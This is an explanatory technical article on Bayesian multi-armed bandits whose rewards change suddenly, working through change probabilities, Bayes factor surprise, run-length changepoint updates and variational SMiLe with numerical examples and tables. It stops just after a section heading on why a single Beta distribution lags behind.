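# Bayesian bandits with sudden reward changes: change probabilities, belief resets, discounting and sliding windows

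## Why does a learner fail if it assumes that rewards never change?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among K options, collects a reward after each choice, and tries to maximize the total reward. The options are called arms, after the slot machine's old nickname, the one-armed bandit. Most of the classical theory assumes that each arm pays out with an initially unknown probability that never changes.

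The assumption that rewards never change is often false. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) gives the examples of a radio user looking for an empty channel, when each channel's chance of being free varies over time, and a website choosing news stories for readers whose interests change. A bandit whose reward probabilities can change during play is called non-stationary. The learner gets no notice of these changes, so it has to judge from successes and failures alone whether its old experience still applies.

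### Beliefs, choices and regret

In the simplest version, each reward is binary (success or failure), and the learner sees only the outcome of the arm it chose. In *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits*, Marković, Stojić and colleagues (2021) attribute the central difficulty to this limited feedback. Each choice has to both earn reward and provide information, but the learner often has the least left to learn about the arm that currently looks best. It therefore faces a trade-off between exploitation, which means playing the arm that looks best, and exploration, which means playing another arm to learn about it.

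A Bayesian learner's belief about an arm is a probability distribution over the arm's current reward probability. The belief it starts with is called the prior. For binary rewards, a convenient prior is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which has mean a/(a + b) and grows narrower as a + b grows. Each success adds one to a, each failure adds one to b, and the beliefs about unplayed arms don't change. Beta(1,1) is the uniform distribution, under which every reward probability is equally plausible. Starting from Beta(1,1), eight successes in a row give Beta(9,1), with mean 0.9, and three failures after that give Beta(9,4), with mean 0.69.

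The two counts don't record the order of the outcomes. Three failures followed by eight successes would also have produced Beta(9,4), though most people would feel very differently about the two arms. The order is irrelevant if the reward probability is fixed, but it matters a great deal once the probability can change.

Thompson sampling chooses an arm by drawing one value at random from the learner's belief about each arm and playing the arm with the highest draw. The method dates from 1933 work on clinical trials. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with three arms. The learner has tried two of them a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. A greedy learner, which always plays the arm with the highest mean, would stay with the 600-success arm indefinitely. Thompson sampling chooses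 that arm with probability 0.82 and the third arm with probability 0.18, and it practically never chooses the arm with 400 successes. Each arm's probability of being chosen equals its probability of being the best arm, given the evidence.

Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods reach a similar compromise without randomness by playing the arm with the highest total of average reward and a bonus for uncertainty. In the version that Garivier and Moulines describe, the bonus on trial t is B√(ξ log t / N), where N is the number of times the learner has played the arm, B is the largest possible reward and ξ is a constant. With B = 1 and ξ = 2, after 1,000 trials an arm with 900 plays gets a bonus of 0.12 and an arm with 100 plays gets 0.37.

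The standard yardstick for such rules is regret, the expected reward lost relative to a player who always chooses the currently best arm. If θ(t, k) is the reward probability of arm k on trial t, and a(t) is the arm the learner plays, then regret after T trials is

R(T) = Σ [ max over k of θ(t, k) − θ(t, a(t)) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Because the maximum is inside the sum, the learner is compared with the best arm on each trial. Suppose two arms give rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, and the values swap halfway through. A learner that always plays the arm that starts at 0.9 does as well as any single arm over the whole game, but it loses 0.8 per trial in the second half relative to the arm that is then best.

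Marković and colleagues also divide regret by T, which gives the regret rate. In a bandit that never changes, good algorithms have regret that grows only logarithmically with T, so the rate falls towards zero. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps losing a constant amount per trial.

### How old evidence outweighs new

Suppose a learner starts from the uniform prior and an arm succeeds on each of its first 100 plays. The learner's belief is then Beta(101,1), with mean 0.99. Now the arm breaks and always fails. Ten failures lower the mean only to 0.90, and it takes 100 to lower it to 0.5. After 1,000 initial successes, it would take 1,000 failures. If the learner knows that a second arm succeeds with probability 0.6, a greedy learner still plays the broken arm for 67 trials after the change, losing about 40 expected successes.

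The learner updates its belief correctly. Under Beta(101,1), the probability of ten failures in a row is about one in fifty trillion, but the learner must still attribute them to bad luck because its model assumes that reward probabilities never change.

Unlike a decline in the favourite arm, an improvement in a neglected arm does not show up in the outcomes the learner sees. *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* (Levy, Touitou and Rosenberg, 2026) points out that an arm can become the best one while old observations still make it look bad, and that a learner which ignores bad arms will never collect the new samples that would correct the error. Suppose a learner has settled on an arm that it knows succeeds 60% of the time, after seeing another arm fail in all ten of its plays, and the other arm now starts to succeed every time. The learner's belief about the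 improved arm is Beta(1,11), so the chance that a Thompson draw from it exceeds 0.6 is 0.4 to the eleventh power, or about one in 24,000 per trial. UCB is less vulnerable because its bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing, though only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of trials.

As Thompson sampling converges on one arm, its exploration falls towards zero, which is desirable only if nothing changes. Russo and colleagues simulated a problem in which the success probabilities changed over time, and averaged the results over 10,000 runs. Ordinary Thompson sampling became less effective as the probabilities changed. A version that moved its beliefs one percent of the way back to the prior on every trial continued to perform reasonably well, although its regret per trial could not fall to zero either, because there was always something new to learn.

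### Kinds of change

A bandit can be non-stationary in several ways. In an abruptly changing bandit, the reward probabilities stay constant for a while and then jump, and the natural measure of difficulty is the number of jumps. In a drifting bandit, the probabilities change a little all the time, and theorists usually set a limit on the total change, called a variation budget.

Reward changes also differ in their cause. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a listener who tires of a genre because a service keeps recommending it with content that goes out of date. An arm is "rested" if its rewards change only when it is played, and "restless" if they change with time regardless of what the learner does.

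What counts as optimal play depends on why rewards change. Restless arms change regardless of what the learner does, so taking the best arm on every trial is optimal, and regret compares the learner with that optimum. Taking the best arm on every trial may no longer be optimal when some arms decay with time and others decay when pulled. Seznec and colleagues construct a problem with one arm of each kind in which a player who knows every current value and always takes the highest still ends up about T/4 short of the best plan. The player can do better by sometimes taking a lower reward that is about to disappear and saving the arm whose reward will still be available later.

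The Bayesian change model and the competing discounting and window methods mainly concern the abrupt and restless case, in which an arm's rewards jump at unknown times whether or not anyone plays it.

### How bad can a single jump be?

In the worst case, a single change in rewards is enough to make the regret of several textbook algorithms grow in proportion to T. This happens through belief inertia, where observations from before the change fix the learner's ranking of the arms, and the learner gathers new observations too slowly, or from the wrong arm, to overturn it. This linear growth can be proved without random rewards, using arms that each give a set reward between 0 and 1 that changes once.

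Explore-Then-Commit fails most easily because it tries every arm a set number of times and then plays the best one for good. Suppose that one of K arms gives a reward of 1 during the trial phase and the others give 0, and that the best arm swaps rewards with another as soon as the algorithm commits. The algorithm loses 1 − 1/K per round on average during the trial phase and 1 per round afterwards, so its total loss over T rounds is at least (1 − 1/K)T.

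An ε-greedy learner never stops exploring, but it can still adapt slowly when rewards change. On each trial, it picks an arm at random with probability ε and otherwise plays the arm with the best average reward. Suppose arm 1 pays 0.5 throughout, and the other arms pay nothing until halfway through the game, when arm 2 starts paying 1. The average for arm 2 reaches 0.5 only when the learner has played it as often since the change as before it. Random exploration reaches arm 2 at the same rate in both halves, so catching up takes, on average, the whole second half. With 400 trials, two arms and ε = 0.1, the learner plays arm 2 about 10 times in the first 200 trials and needs about 200 more trials to play it another 10 times. Raising ε does not shorten the wait, because it also increases the number of times the learner plays arm 2 before the change. With a different reward sequence to cover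 very small values of ε, the worst-case loss over T trials is at least T/8 for every ε.

UCB explores more cleverly, and defeating it takes a more carefully chosen sequence of rewards. In one example, there are two arms and T = 10,000 trials, and UCB uses the bonus √(2 log T / N), where T is known in advance and N is the number of times the arm has been played. Both arms pay nothing for the first 1,200 trials, so UCB alternates and plays each 600 times. Then arm 1 starts to pay 1 and arm 2 starts to pay 0.18. The arms are tied, so UCB picks arm 2 next with probability one half. If it does, the small reward raises arm 2's average by slightly more than the extra play shrinks its bonus. This puts arm 2 ahead, and it stays ahead after every later play. UCB then never tries arm 1 in the remaining 8,800 trials and earns about 7,200 less than it would have by playing arm 1.

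The worst-case regret of UCB exceeds 0.07(1 − 1/K)T whenever T is larger than 4K log T. The same bound holds when the bonus uses the current trial number instead of T, even though UCB then eventually tries every arm again. These proofs do not extend to Thompson sampling, but its Beta counts also retain old observations that slow its response to a change.

### What forgetting costs

The crudest remedy is to reset the learner on a schedule. If the game is divided into d equal blocks and the learner starts afresh in each, a single jump can spoil only one block, which cuts the linear loss to 1/d of what it was. Several jumps can each spoil a different block, so the resets no longer protect the learner once the jumps outnumber the blocks.

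Restarts also add regret when nothing changes, because the learner has to find the best arm again in each of the d blocks. For any algorithm, the worst-case regret in a bandit without changes is at least √(KT)/20, and restarting in d blocks raises this lower bound to √(KdT)/20. With 25 blocks, the bound is five times higher even if the rewards never change. Scheduled restarts therefore mostly help a learner that has a fair idea of how many changes to expect.

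Averages over simulated problems show a similar trade-off. *When May a Bandit Leave Its Anchor?* (Gulati, Wang and Au, 2026) compares a variant of Thompson sampling that keeps its full history with a learner that also holds a short-memory belief and relies on it as soon as recent outcomes disagree with the long record. In 1,820 bandits without any change, the full-history learner had a regret rate of 0.0116 and the forgetful learner 0.0294. On 4,500 runs built from reward paths in earlier literature, the forgetful learner did clearly better, with 0.1414 against 0.2157. But on a further 16,380 changing bandits, the full-history learner did slightly better, with 0.0494 against 0.0540, so change alone evidently does not make forgetting the better choice.

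More exploration doesn't always help, because information about which arm is currently best can go out of date before the learner uses it. *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (Song, Russo and Pacchiano, 2026) shows this with an extreme case in which the reward probabilities of two arms change at random on every trial, independently of the past. Always playing the arm with the better long-run average earns 0.35 per trial. Thompson sampling earns 0.325 because it keeps exploring, even though nothing it learns can help on the next trial.

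A learner needs a way to discard old evidence when it no longer applies and to keep it otherwise. It can infer from the outcomes whether a change has occurred, and reset its beliefs towards the prior when one probably has. Discounting multiplies the weight of all old evidence by a constant slightly below one on every trial, so that the evidence fades at a steady rate. A sliding window gives the most recent outcomes full weight and drops everything older.

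## How does one outcome reveal that a change may have occurred?

To infer from successes and failures whether rewards have changed, a learner needs an assumption about how changes happen. A common one is that rewards change at the start of each trial with probability ρ, the change probability, independently of earlier trials. If a change occurs, each arm gets a new reward probability drawn from the prior. Otherwise, all reward probabilities stay the same. The learner cannot see whether a change has occurred. It then picks an arm and sees the outcome.

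Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, give the example of a friend who crosses a river every day on her walk from her office to a coffee shop. Her arrival time varies a little with traffic and workload. When a new bridge opens, she starts to arrive earlier. Someone waiting in the coffee shop could tell from her arrival times alone that something had changed.

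### The change process

Let c(t) be 1 if a change occurs on trial t and 0 if it doesn't. The model that Marković and colleagues use for binary rewards is then

c(t) = 1 with probability ρ, and c(t) = 0 with probability 1 − ρ

θ(t, k) = θ(t − 1, k) if c(t) = 0

θ(t, k) = a new draw from Beta(a0, b0) if c(t) = 1

where θ(t, k) is again arm k's reward probability. The first trial counts as a change, so the same prior covers the start of the game and every fresh start after it. The coin tosses don't depend on each other or on the learner's choices.

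A new reward probability is independent of the old one, so the two can be close. With a uniform prior, an arm at 0.9 that changes has a one-in-five chance of ending up between 0.8 and 1, which hardly matters to the learner. The model also describes only what the learner assumes. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) stress in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* that the real environment may follow other rules.

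The coin determines how far apart changes tend to be. The next change comes exactly n trials after the last one if the coin comes up "no change" n − 1 times and then "change". This has probability (1 − ρ)^(n−1) ρ, so the gap between changes follows a geometric distribution. The learner always waits at least one trial for a change, and with probability 1 − ρ that trial brings no change and the wait starts again. The mean gap M therefore satisfies M = 1 + (1 − ρ)M, which gives M = 1/ρ. Some papers start from the mean instead. For example, *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) sets the change probability to 1/β, where β is the average gap.

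With ρ = 0.05, changes are 20 trials apart on average, but the gaps vary a lot. Slightly more than half last 14 trials or fewer, 5% last a single trial, and slightly under 5% last more than 60.

The process is also memoryless. If an arm has gone s trials without a change, the probability that it goes another n without one is (1 − ρ)^(s+n) / (1 − ρ)^s = (1 − ρ)^n, which does not depend on s. An arm that has been stable for 200 trials is no more likely to change on the next trial than one that has just changed. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) allows for other patterns through a hazard function, the probability that a stable stretch ends at a given length if it has lasted that long. The hazard is constant at ρ when the gaps between changes are geometrically distributed.

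Experimenters often prefer a process in which the chance of a change depends on the time since the last one. Foucault and Meyniel (2024), in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, asked people to track a hidden probability that could not change for six observations after each change, and then changed with probability 1/20 per observation. The six-observation minimum raises the average gap between changes from 20 observations to about 26. They also required each change to alter the odds at least fourfold, so that a probability of 0.9 had to fall to 0.69 or lower. Both rules exclude changes that even an ideal learner would barely detect, and that a constant change probability alone would allow.

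### One coin or many?

In the process above, all arms change at once. Mellor and Shapiro (2013), in *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, call this global switching and contrast it with per-arm switching, in which each arm changes independently with probability ρ. With ten arms and ρ = 0.05, global switching changes all ten arms on 5% of trials, while per-arm switching changes at least one arm on about 40% of trials (1 − 0.95^10), but usually only one.

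If changes are global, a failure on a trusted arm is evidence about every arm, because all arms change together. If changes are per-arm, the failure is evidence only about the arm that produced it. In Mellor and Shapiro's per-arm algorithm, the update for an unplayed arm has no evidence term, so the probability that the arm changed on that trial stays at ρ. With ρ = 0.05, an arm that goes unplayed for 20 trials has a 64% probability of having changed at least once.

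The calculation for the arm that the learner did play is the same either way.

### From the outcome to a change probability

Suppose the learner plays an arm and sees an outcome. Either the arm's reward probability has just changed, or it hasn't. If it has, past results for the arm no longer matter, and the prior gives the outcome's probability, q0. If it hasn't, the learner's current belief gives the outcome's probability, q. For both the prior and the current belief, the probability of a success is the mean of the distribution, and the probability of a failure is one minus that mean.

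Before the outcome, the probability of a change is ρ. So the probability of a change together with this outcome is ρ q0, and the probability of no change together with this outcome is (1 − ρ) q. Bayes' rule divides the first by the sum of the two:

γ_t = ρ q0 / [ρ q0 + (1 − ρ) q]

Dividing top and bottom by (1 − ρ) q gives

γ_t = mS / (1 + mS), with m = ρ/(1 − ρ) and S = q0/q

The posterior change probability γ_t is the probability that a change occurred on trial t, given everything observed up to and including that trial's outcome. The learner can use it to decide how far to move its belief back towards the prior.

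The outcome multiplies the odds of a change by S, from m to mS. Statisticians call a ratio like S a Bayes factor, and Liakoni and colleagues named this one the Bayes factor surprise. They point out that the definition is not arbitrary, because the ratio appears in the exact Bayesian update for this change process.

The learner in the earlier example has a Beta(9,1) belief about an arm, a uniform prior and ρ = 0.05. If the arm fails, the outcome has probability 0.5 under the prior and 0.1 under the belief, so S = 5. With m = 1/19, this gives γ = 0.208. A success would instead give S = 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and γ = 0.028.

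The following table shows where these numbers come from by counting cases across 1,000 trials on which the learner holds this belief, assuming the belief and the change model are right.

| | Failure | Success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| No change | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Of the 120 failures, 25 (20.8%) follow a change. Failures are five times as common after a change as without one, but changes are so rare that most failures still occur without one. Of the 880 successes, 25 (2.8%) follow a change, so a success is mild evidence against a change and lowers its probability from the initial 5%. The average of γ, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, is exactly 0.05, because the expected probability of a change after an observation must equal the probability before it.

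When S = 1, the outcome is equally likely with or without a change, so γ stays at ρ. The effect of a given S also depends on how often the learner expects changes. The same failure, with S = 5, gives γ = 0.048 if ρ is 0.01 and γ = 0.56 if ρ is 0.2.

The direction of this ratio is worth checking before implementing it from the literature. Equation 18 in the preprint by Marković and colleagues has the probability of the outcome without a change in the numerator and the probability with a change in the denominator. Taken literally, it would give γ = 0.010 after the failure and 0.087 after the success, so a change would seem more probable after the expected outcome than after the surprising one. Their text describes γ as the posterior probability of a change, which requires the opposite ratio. Liakoni and colleagues put the probability under the prior, which applies after a change, in the numerator,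 and Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) do the same in the journal version of *Learning in Volatile Environments With the Bayes Factor Surprise*. Mellor and Shapiro make a similar slip when they define the change process, where the hazard function appears as the probability of staying the same, although they later use it as the probability of switching.

### Why one success or failure proves so little

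Even after eight straight successes, a single failure leaves a change far less likely than not. γ exceeds one half only when mS exceeds 1, which requires S to be greater than 19 when ρ = 0.05. After n successes from a uniform prior, the learner's belief is Beta(n + 1, 1), a failure has probability 1/(n + 2), and S is (n + 2)/2. A change is therefore the more likely explanation for a single failure only after at least 37 successes in a row, or at least 197 if changes occur once in 100 trials on average.

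These figures are for a belief that only counts successes. A learner that applies the change model on every trial is less certain of the arm's reward probability, because a change may have occurred during the run of successes, and then only the last few successes would be evidence about the current probability. For that learner, a failure after 37 successes gives an S of about 10 and a γ of about 0.35. Even after several thousand successes, a failure would give an S below 19.

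A single outcome gives even weaker evidence against a change. No outcome can have a probability above 1, so with a uniform prior S never falls below 0.5. At ρ = 0.05, one outcome can therefore lower the change probability only to 0.026, however confident the learner is.

Binary outcomes limit how strongly a single outcome can signal a change. Foucault and Meyniel compare their probability task with one in which people estimate where a hidden person is standing from where that person's snowballs land. The landing points scatter around the thrower with a standard deviation of one-thirtieth of the width of the scale. Suppose a learner is sure that the thrower is in the middle, and that after a move the thrower could be anywhere. For a snowball that lands four standard deviations away, S is about 250, and with ρ = 0.05, γ is 0.93. A failure can never be that surprising, because it is one of only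 two possible outcomes, and both occur from time to time for any arm whose success probability is not close to 0 or 1.

For an ideal learner in the snowball task, the posterior change probability accounts for most of the variation in how strongly it reacts to each new observation. In the task with binary outcomes, Foucault and Meyniel found that the learner's existing uncertainty matters more. A change in this task shows up over several outcomes, and the learner reacts more strongly as its confidence in the old estimate falls.

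γ_t is the probability of a change on trial t only. After two failures in a row, the most likely time for a change may well be the earlier trial, which γ_t for the second trial doesn't include. So γ_t can be low even when there is strong reason to suspect a recent change.

Papers also differ on when in the trial the coin toss happens. Here it happens before the outcome, so the outcome is evidence about it. In Mellor and Shapiro's algorithm, it happens after the outcome and before the next choice. The probability of the newest possible change is then always ρ, whatever the learner has just seen, and the learner gets evidence about that change one trial later. Both conventions describe the same process, but a reader comparing formulas across papers can easily be off by one trial.

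### Unlikely outcomes that are no sign of change

Surprise usually refers to an improbable outcome, and its standard measure is Shannon surprise, the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability. In the worked example, once the learner allows for a possible change, it should expect a failure with probability 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.12. The Shannon surprise of a failure is −ln 0.12 = 2.12, and that of a success is 0.13.

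Both measures are higher for the failure. With a uniform prior, they always agree on which outcome is more surprising, and Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that this holds for any prior that makes all outcomes equally probable. Under such a prior, q0 is the same for every outcome, so S depends only on the outcome's probability under the current belief.

The measures diverge when the prior favours one outcome. The next table keeps the belief at Beta(9,1) and ρ at 0.05, and varies only what the learner expects of an arm after a change.

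| Prior | Failure probability under the prior | S of a failure | γ after a failure | Shannon surprise of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(4,1) | 0.2 | 2 | 0.095 | 2.25 |
| Beta(1,1) | 0.5 | 5 | 0.208 | 2.12 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.8 | 8 | 0.296 | 2.00 |

As failures become more common under the prior, S for a failure rises and its Shannon surprise falls. If most new arms are bad, a failure is good evidence that a new arm has replaced the old one, but the learner should also have expected a failure slightly more.

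The two measures can also rank outcomes in opposite orders for the same learner. Suppose the prior is Beta(4,1), so that new arms succeed 80% of the time on average, and the learner believes that arm A also succeeds 80% of the time, but arm B only 30%. A failure on arm A has a Shannon surprise of 1.61, against 1.12 for a success on arm B. The failure has S = 1 and leaves the change probability γ at 0.05, because failures on arm A would be just as rare after a change. The success on arm B has S = 2.67 and raises γ to 0.12. A learner that reset its beliefs after every improbable outcome would therefore react to the failure on arm A, even though it is not evidence of a change.

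The learner can still calculate γ from Shannon surprise by computing the surprise twice, once under its current belief and once under the prior. Liakoni and colleagues show that γ equals ρ times e raised to the first value minus the second. For the failure in the worked example, the values are 2.12 and 0.69, so γ is 0.05 × e^1.43, which is again 0.208. Modirshanechi and colleagues also define a version of Shannon surprise that ignores possible changes when predicting the outcome. With that version, the values are 2.30 and 0.69, and e raised to their difference equals S, which is 5.

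The distinction matters to neuroscientists who study which measure of surprise pupil size or brain activity reflects. Most of the experiments that Modirshanechi and colleagues list use flat priors, under which the two measures rank outcomes identically, so these experiments cannot distinguish between them. Liakoni and colleagues propose an experiment that could. People would predict a number whose hidden average is drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. Suppose someone currently predicts 1, and the next number is either 0.5 or 1.5. Both are equally far from the prediction, but 0.5 is closer to where new averages tend to fall. If the numbers scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5, as in their simulation, S is 2.2 times as high for 0.5 as for 1.5, while Shannon surprise is higher for 1.5.

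## How are beliefs reset when the change itself is uncertain?

In the running example, after one failure on a trusted arm, the probability that the arm has changed is 0.208. A learner should discard the eight earlier successes if the arm has changed, and add the failure to its existing counts if it has not. Exact Bayesian inference computes the belief for each case and averages the two, weighting each by the probability of that case.

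### The exact update

Because a change may have occurred at the start of trial t, the learner's belief about the current reward probability θ, just before it sees the outcome, is

(1 − ρ) × old belief(θ) + ρ × prior(θ)

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability of the outcome at each value of θ, and then rescales the result so that it sums to one. Multiplying the old belief by the outcome's probability gives q times the belief that ordinary counting would produce, where q is the outcome's overall probability under the old belief. In the same way, the prior gives q0 times the prior updated by this one outcome. The two parts have weights in proportion to (1 − ρ)q and ρq0, which after rescaling are 1 − γ_t and γ_t:

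new belief = (1 − γ_t) × (old belief updated by the outcome) + γ_t × (prior updated by that outcome alone)

Liakoni and colleagues prove that this rule is equivalent to exact Bayesian inference under the change process. They describe it as a trade-off between combining the outcome with the old evidence and forgetting everything except the outcome. Both parts include the outcome because a change on trial t happens before that trial's outcome, so the outcome is the first observation of the new reward probability.

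After the first failure, the learner in the example therefore believes

0.792 × Beta(9,2) + 0.208 × Beta(1,2)

The two parts have means of 0.818 and 0.333, so the mean of the whole belief is 0.717. Ordinary counting would leave it at 0.818.

This belief is no longer a Beta distribution. Its density starts at 0.42 for a reward probability of zero, falls below 0.3 at around 0.4, and then climbs to a peak of about 3.1 near 0.89. There is some density at the low end because the arm may have become a bad one, and the peak is there because the arm may still be as good as before. No Beta distribution has a peak in the middle of its range and a second high point at one end. The learner can therefore no longer summarize its belief with two counts, and the next outcome makes the belief even more complicated.

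### Tracking the last change

A change may or may not have occurred on each trial after the first, so t trials allow 2^(t−1) different histories, or 524,288 for 20 trials. But outcomes from before the latest change carry no information about the current reward probability, so all histories with the same latest change lead to the same belief. After 20 trials, the learner only needs to consider 20 possibilities, one for each trial on which the current reward probability may have begun.

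Each possible time of the last change corresponds to a run length, which is the number of trials since that change, counting the trial on which it happened. A run length of 1 means the change happened on the current trial. According to Mellor and Shapiro, two pairs of researchers (Fearnhead and Liu, and Adams and MacKay) independently worked out how to update the probabilities of all run lengths after each observation.

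The learner stores a weight w(r) for each run length r, which is its current probability, along with the two Beta counts that apply if r is correct. On each trial it then does the following:

1. For each stored run length r, compute q(r), the probability of the outcome under that run length's Beta distribution.
2. Let each run length grow by one, and give it the weight (1 − ρ) × q(r) × w(r).
3. Add a new run length of 1 with weight ρ × q0.
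4. Divide all weights by their sum.
5. Add the outcome to the counts of every run length, where the new one starts from the prior.

After step 4, the weight of the new run length is exactly γ_t. The weights of the old run lengths add up to 1 − γ_t, and the outcome shifts weight among them toward those that gave it a higher probability.

The table follows the example through three failures in a row. Each row is one possible time for the last change.

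| Last change | Weight after 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 3 failures | Belief after 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failures | 0.792 | 0.466 | 0.217 | Beta(9,4) |
| On the first failure | 0.208 | 0.449 | 0.628 | Beta(1,4) |
| On the second failure | – | 0.085 | 0.106 | Beta(1,3) |
| On the third failure | – | – | 0.049 | Beta(1,2) |
| Mean of the whole belief | 0.717 | 0.490 | 0.319 | |

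For example, the probability of the second failure is 2/11 under Beta(9,2) and 2/3 under Beta(1,2). The three unscaled weights are 0.95 × 0.182 × 0.792 = 0.137, 0.95 × 0.667 × 0.208 = 0.132, and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Dividing by their sum, 0.294, gives the second column of weights.

The example starts from a belief that only counts successes, which has a mean of 0.9. A learner that had applied the recursion from the first trial would assign a probability of 0.85 to the full run of eight and spread the rest over shorter runs, giving a mean of 0.885.

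*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* places the possible change after the outcome, as Mellor and Shapiro's algorithm does. The weight of run length 0 is therefore always ρ, so it can't serve as an alarm signal. The evidence from the latest outcome appears in the weight of run length 1, which in this version is (1 − ρ)γ_t.

If the hazard function isn't constant, the learner replaces ρ with a separate change probability for each run length. The first run may also have begun at an unknown time before the first observation. Adams and MacKay handle this case by spreading the initial weight over many run lengths, in proportion to the probability that a run lasts longer than each of them.

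The five steps also work for rewards that aren't binary, as long as the learner can compute the probability of an observation for each run length. Adams and MacKay applied the method to 4,050 measurements of magnetic response taken while drilling a well, where the average jumps as the drill passes from one layer of rock to another. They set the change probability to 1/250. The inferred run length dropped to zero near the visible jumps, and predictions of the next measurement became less certain immediately afterwards, because little of the earlier data still applied. They also used the method to track the volatility of the Dow Jones index and the rate of coal mining disasters.

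### What exactness costs

The list of run lengths grows by one on every trial, so the memory and the computation per trial grow in proportion to the number of trials. Over 10,000 trials, the learner makes about 50 million updates, compared with 10,000 for a learner that stores a single Beta distribution.

In practice, most run lengths soon have negligible weight. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping those in the tail of the distribution once their combined weight is below a threshold such as 0.0001. The average computation per trial then stays roughly constant, on the order of the expected run length, although the list can still grow long during a long stable stretch. Particle methods instead keep at most a fixed number of run lengths.

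With several arms, Mellor and Shapiro need only one list of run lengths if changes are global, and each entry holds a pair of counts for every arm. If changes are per-arm, each arm has its own list.

The mixture is easy to sample from, so it suits Thompson sampling. Mellor and Shapiro first draw a run length according to the weights, then draw a reward probability from that run length's Beta distribution. After the three failures in the example, 22% of the draws would come from Beta(9,4), as if nothing had changed, and 63% from Beta(1,4).

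*Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Bandits with Resets* (Viappiani, 2013) compares several ways of choosing arms in simulated bandits with the same kind of sudden change, focusing on Thompson sampling. In that paper, a "reset" happens when the environment re-initializes the quality of the arms, which it does from time to time. A belief reset is the learner's response to such an event, but the learner can reset its beliefs when no arm has changed, or fail to reset them when one has.

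### Why the posterior change probability is a poor alarm

Over the three failures, γ_t falls from 0.208 to 0.085 to 0.049, while the probability that a change occurred somewhere among the failures rises from 0.208 to 0.534 to 0.783. So the learner becomes fairly sure that the arm has changed, even though γ_t ends slightly below its prior value of 0.05.

γ_t covers only a change on the current trial, and an earlier change explains the later failures better. After the first failure, the belief already includes a component, Beta(1,2), that makes further failures likely. The second failure is therefore less surprising than the first, and the third is hardly surprising at all. The Bayes factor surprise S falls from 5 to 1.77 to 0.98. If the failures continue for dozens of trials, γ_t settles below 0.03, even though the learner is by then practically certain that the arm has changed.

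The run-length weights accumulate the evidence for a change. Before the first failure, the odds of a change on that trial were 1 to 19. The first failure is five times as probable if a change has just happened as under Beta(9,1). The second is 3.67 times as probable under Beta(1,2) as under Beta(9,2), and the third is three times as probable under Beta(1,3) as under Beta(9,3). Together, the three failures multiply the odds by 55, from 1 to 19 up to 2.9 to 1 in favour of a change on the first failure over no change.

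A learner that uses only γ_t would miss this change at any alarm threshold above 0.208. This is less of a problem when a single observation can be overwhelming evidence of a change, as when a snowball lands far from where the thrower was standing. Liakoni and colleagues suggest that a learner that stores only one belief could locate changes by looking for peaks in surprise, but those peaks are often low when each outcome is just a success or a failure.

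The exact learner keeps the old history in its list, so it can use that history again if the arm seems not to have changed. Suppose the three failures were bad luck and the arm then succeeds twice. The probability that nothing has changed since before the failures rises from 0.217 to 0.435 after the first success and to 0.552 after the second. The estimated mean recovers from 0.319 to 0.648 because the two successes also restore weight to the eight earlier ones.

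### Variational SMiLe: a soft reset with two counts

A learner with limited memory can force its belief back into a single Beta distribution after every trial. Liakoni and colleagues do this by averaging the logarithms of the two updated beliefs instead of the beliefs themselves:

log(new belief) = (1 − γ_t) × log(old belief updated by the outcome) + γ_t × log(prior updated by that outcome alone) + constant

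The constant ensures that the probabilities sum to one. Apart from such a constant, the logarithm of a Beta(a, b) density is (a − 1) log θ + (b − 1) log(1 − θ). A weighted average of two expressions of this form has the same form, so the new belief is again a Beta distribution. Let y_t be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The number that multiplies log θ in the average is

(1 − γ_t)(a_(t−1) + y_t − 1) + γ_t(a0 + y_t − 1) = (1 − γ_t)a_(t−1) + γ_t a0 + y_t − 1

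This must equal a_t − 1, and the same calculation works for b. The complete update is therefore

a_t = (1 − γ_t)a_(t−1) + γ_t a0 + y_t

b_t = (1 − γ_t)b_(t−1) + γ_t b0 + 1 − y_t

The learner moves its counts towards those of the prior by the fraction γ_t, then adds the new outcome in full. This rule is called variational SMiLe (surprise minimization learning). Each trial takes the same small amount of computation, however many trials came before.

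For the first failure, γ is 0.208 as before. The success count becomes 0.792 × 9 + 0.208 × 1 = 7.33, and the failure count becomes 0.792 × 1 + 0.208 × 1 + 1 = 2. The new belief is Beta(7.33, 2), with mean 0.786. On the following trials, the learner computes γ from this simplified belief, so its values (0.109 for the second failure and 0.080 for the third) differ from the exact ones.

| Mean belief | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 3 failures |
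|---|---|---|---|
| No resetting | 0.818 | 0.750 | 0.692 |
| Variational SMiLe | 0.786 | 0.697 | 0.623 |
| Exact update | 0.717 | 0.490 | 0.319 |

Variational SMiLe responds faster than ordinary counting, but in this example it stays much closer to ordinary counting than to the exact answer. If the failures continue, the exact mean is below one half after two failures, the variational SMiLe mean after six, and the ordinary counting mean after nine.

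The rule also discounts old evidence slightly when nothing changes, because γ_t never reaches zero. With ρ = 0.05 and a uniform prior, even an endless run of successes leaves the belief at about Beta(39,1). This limits how much old evidence new observations have to outweigh after a later change.

### Why one Beta distribution lags behind

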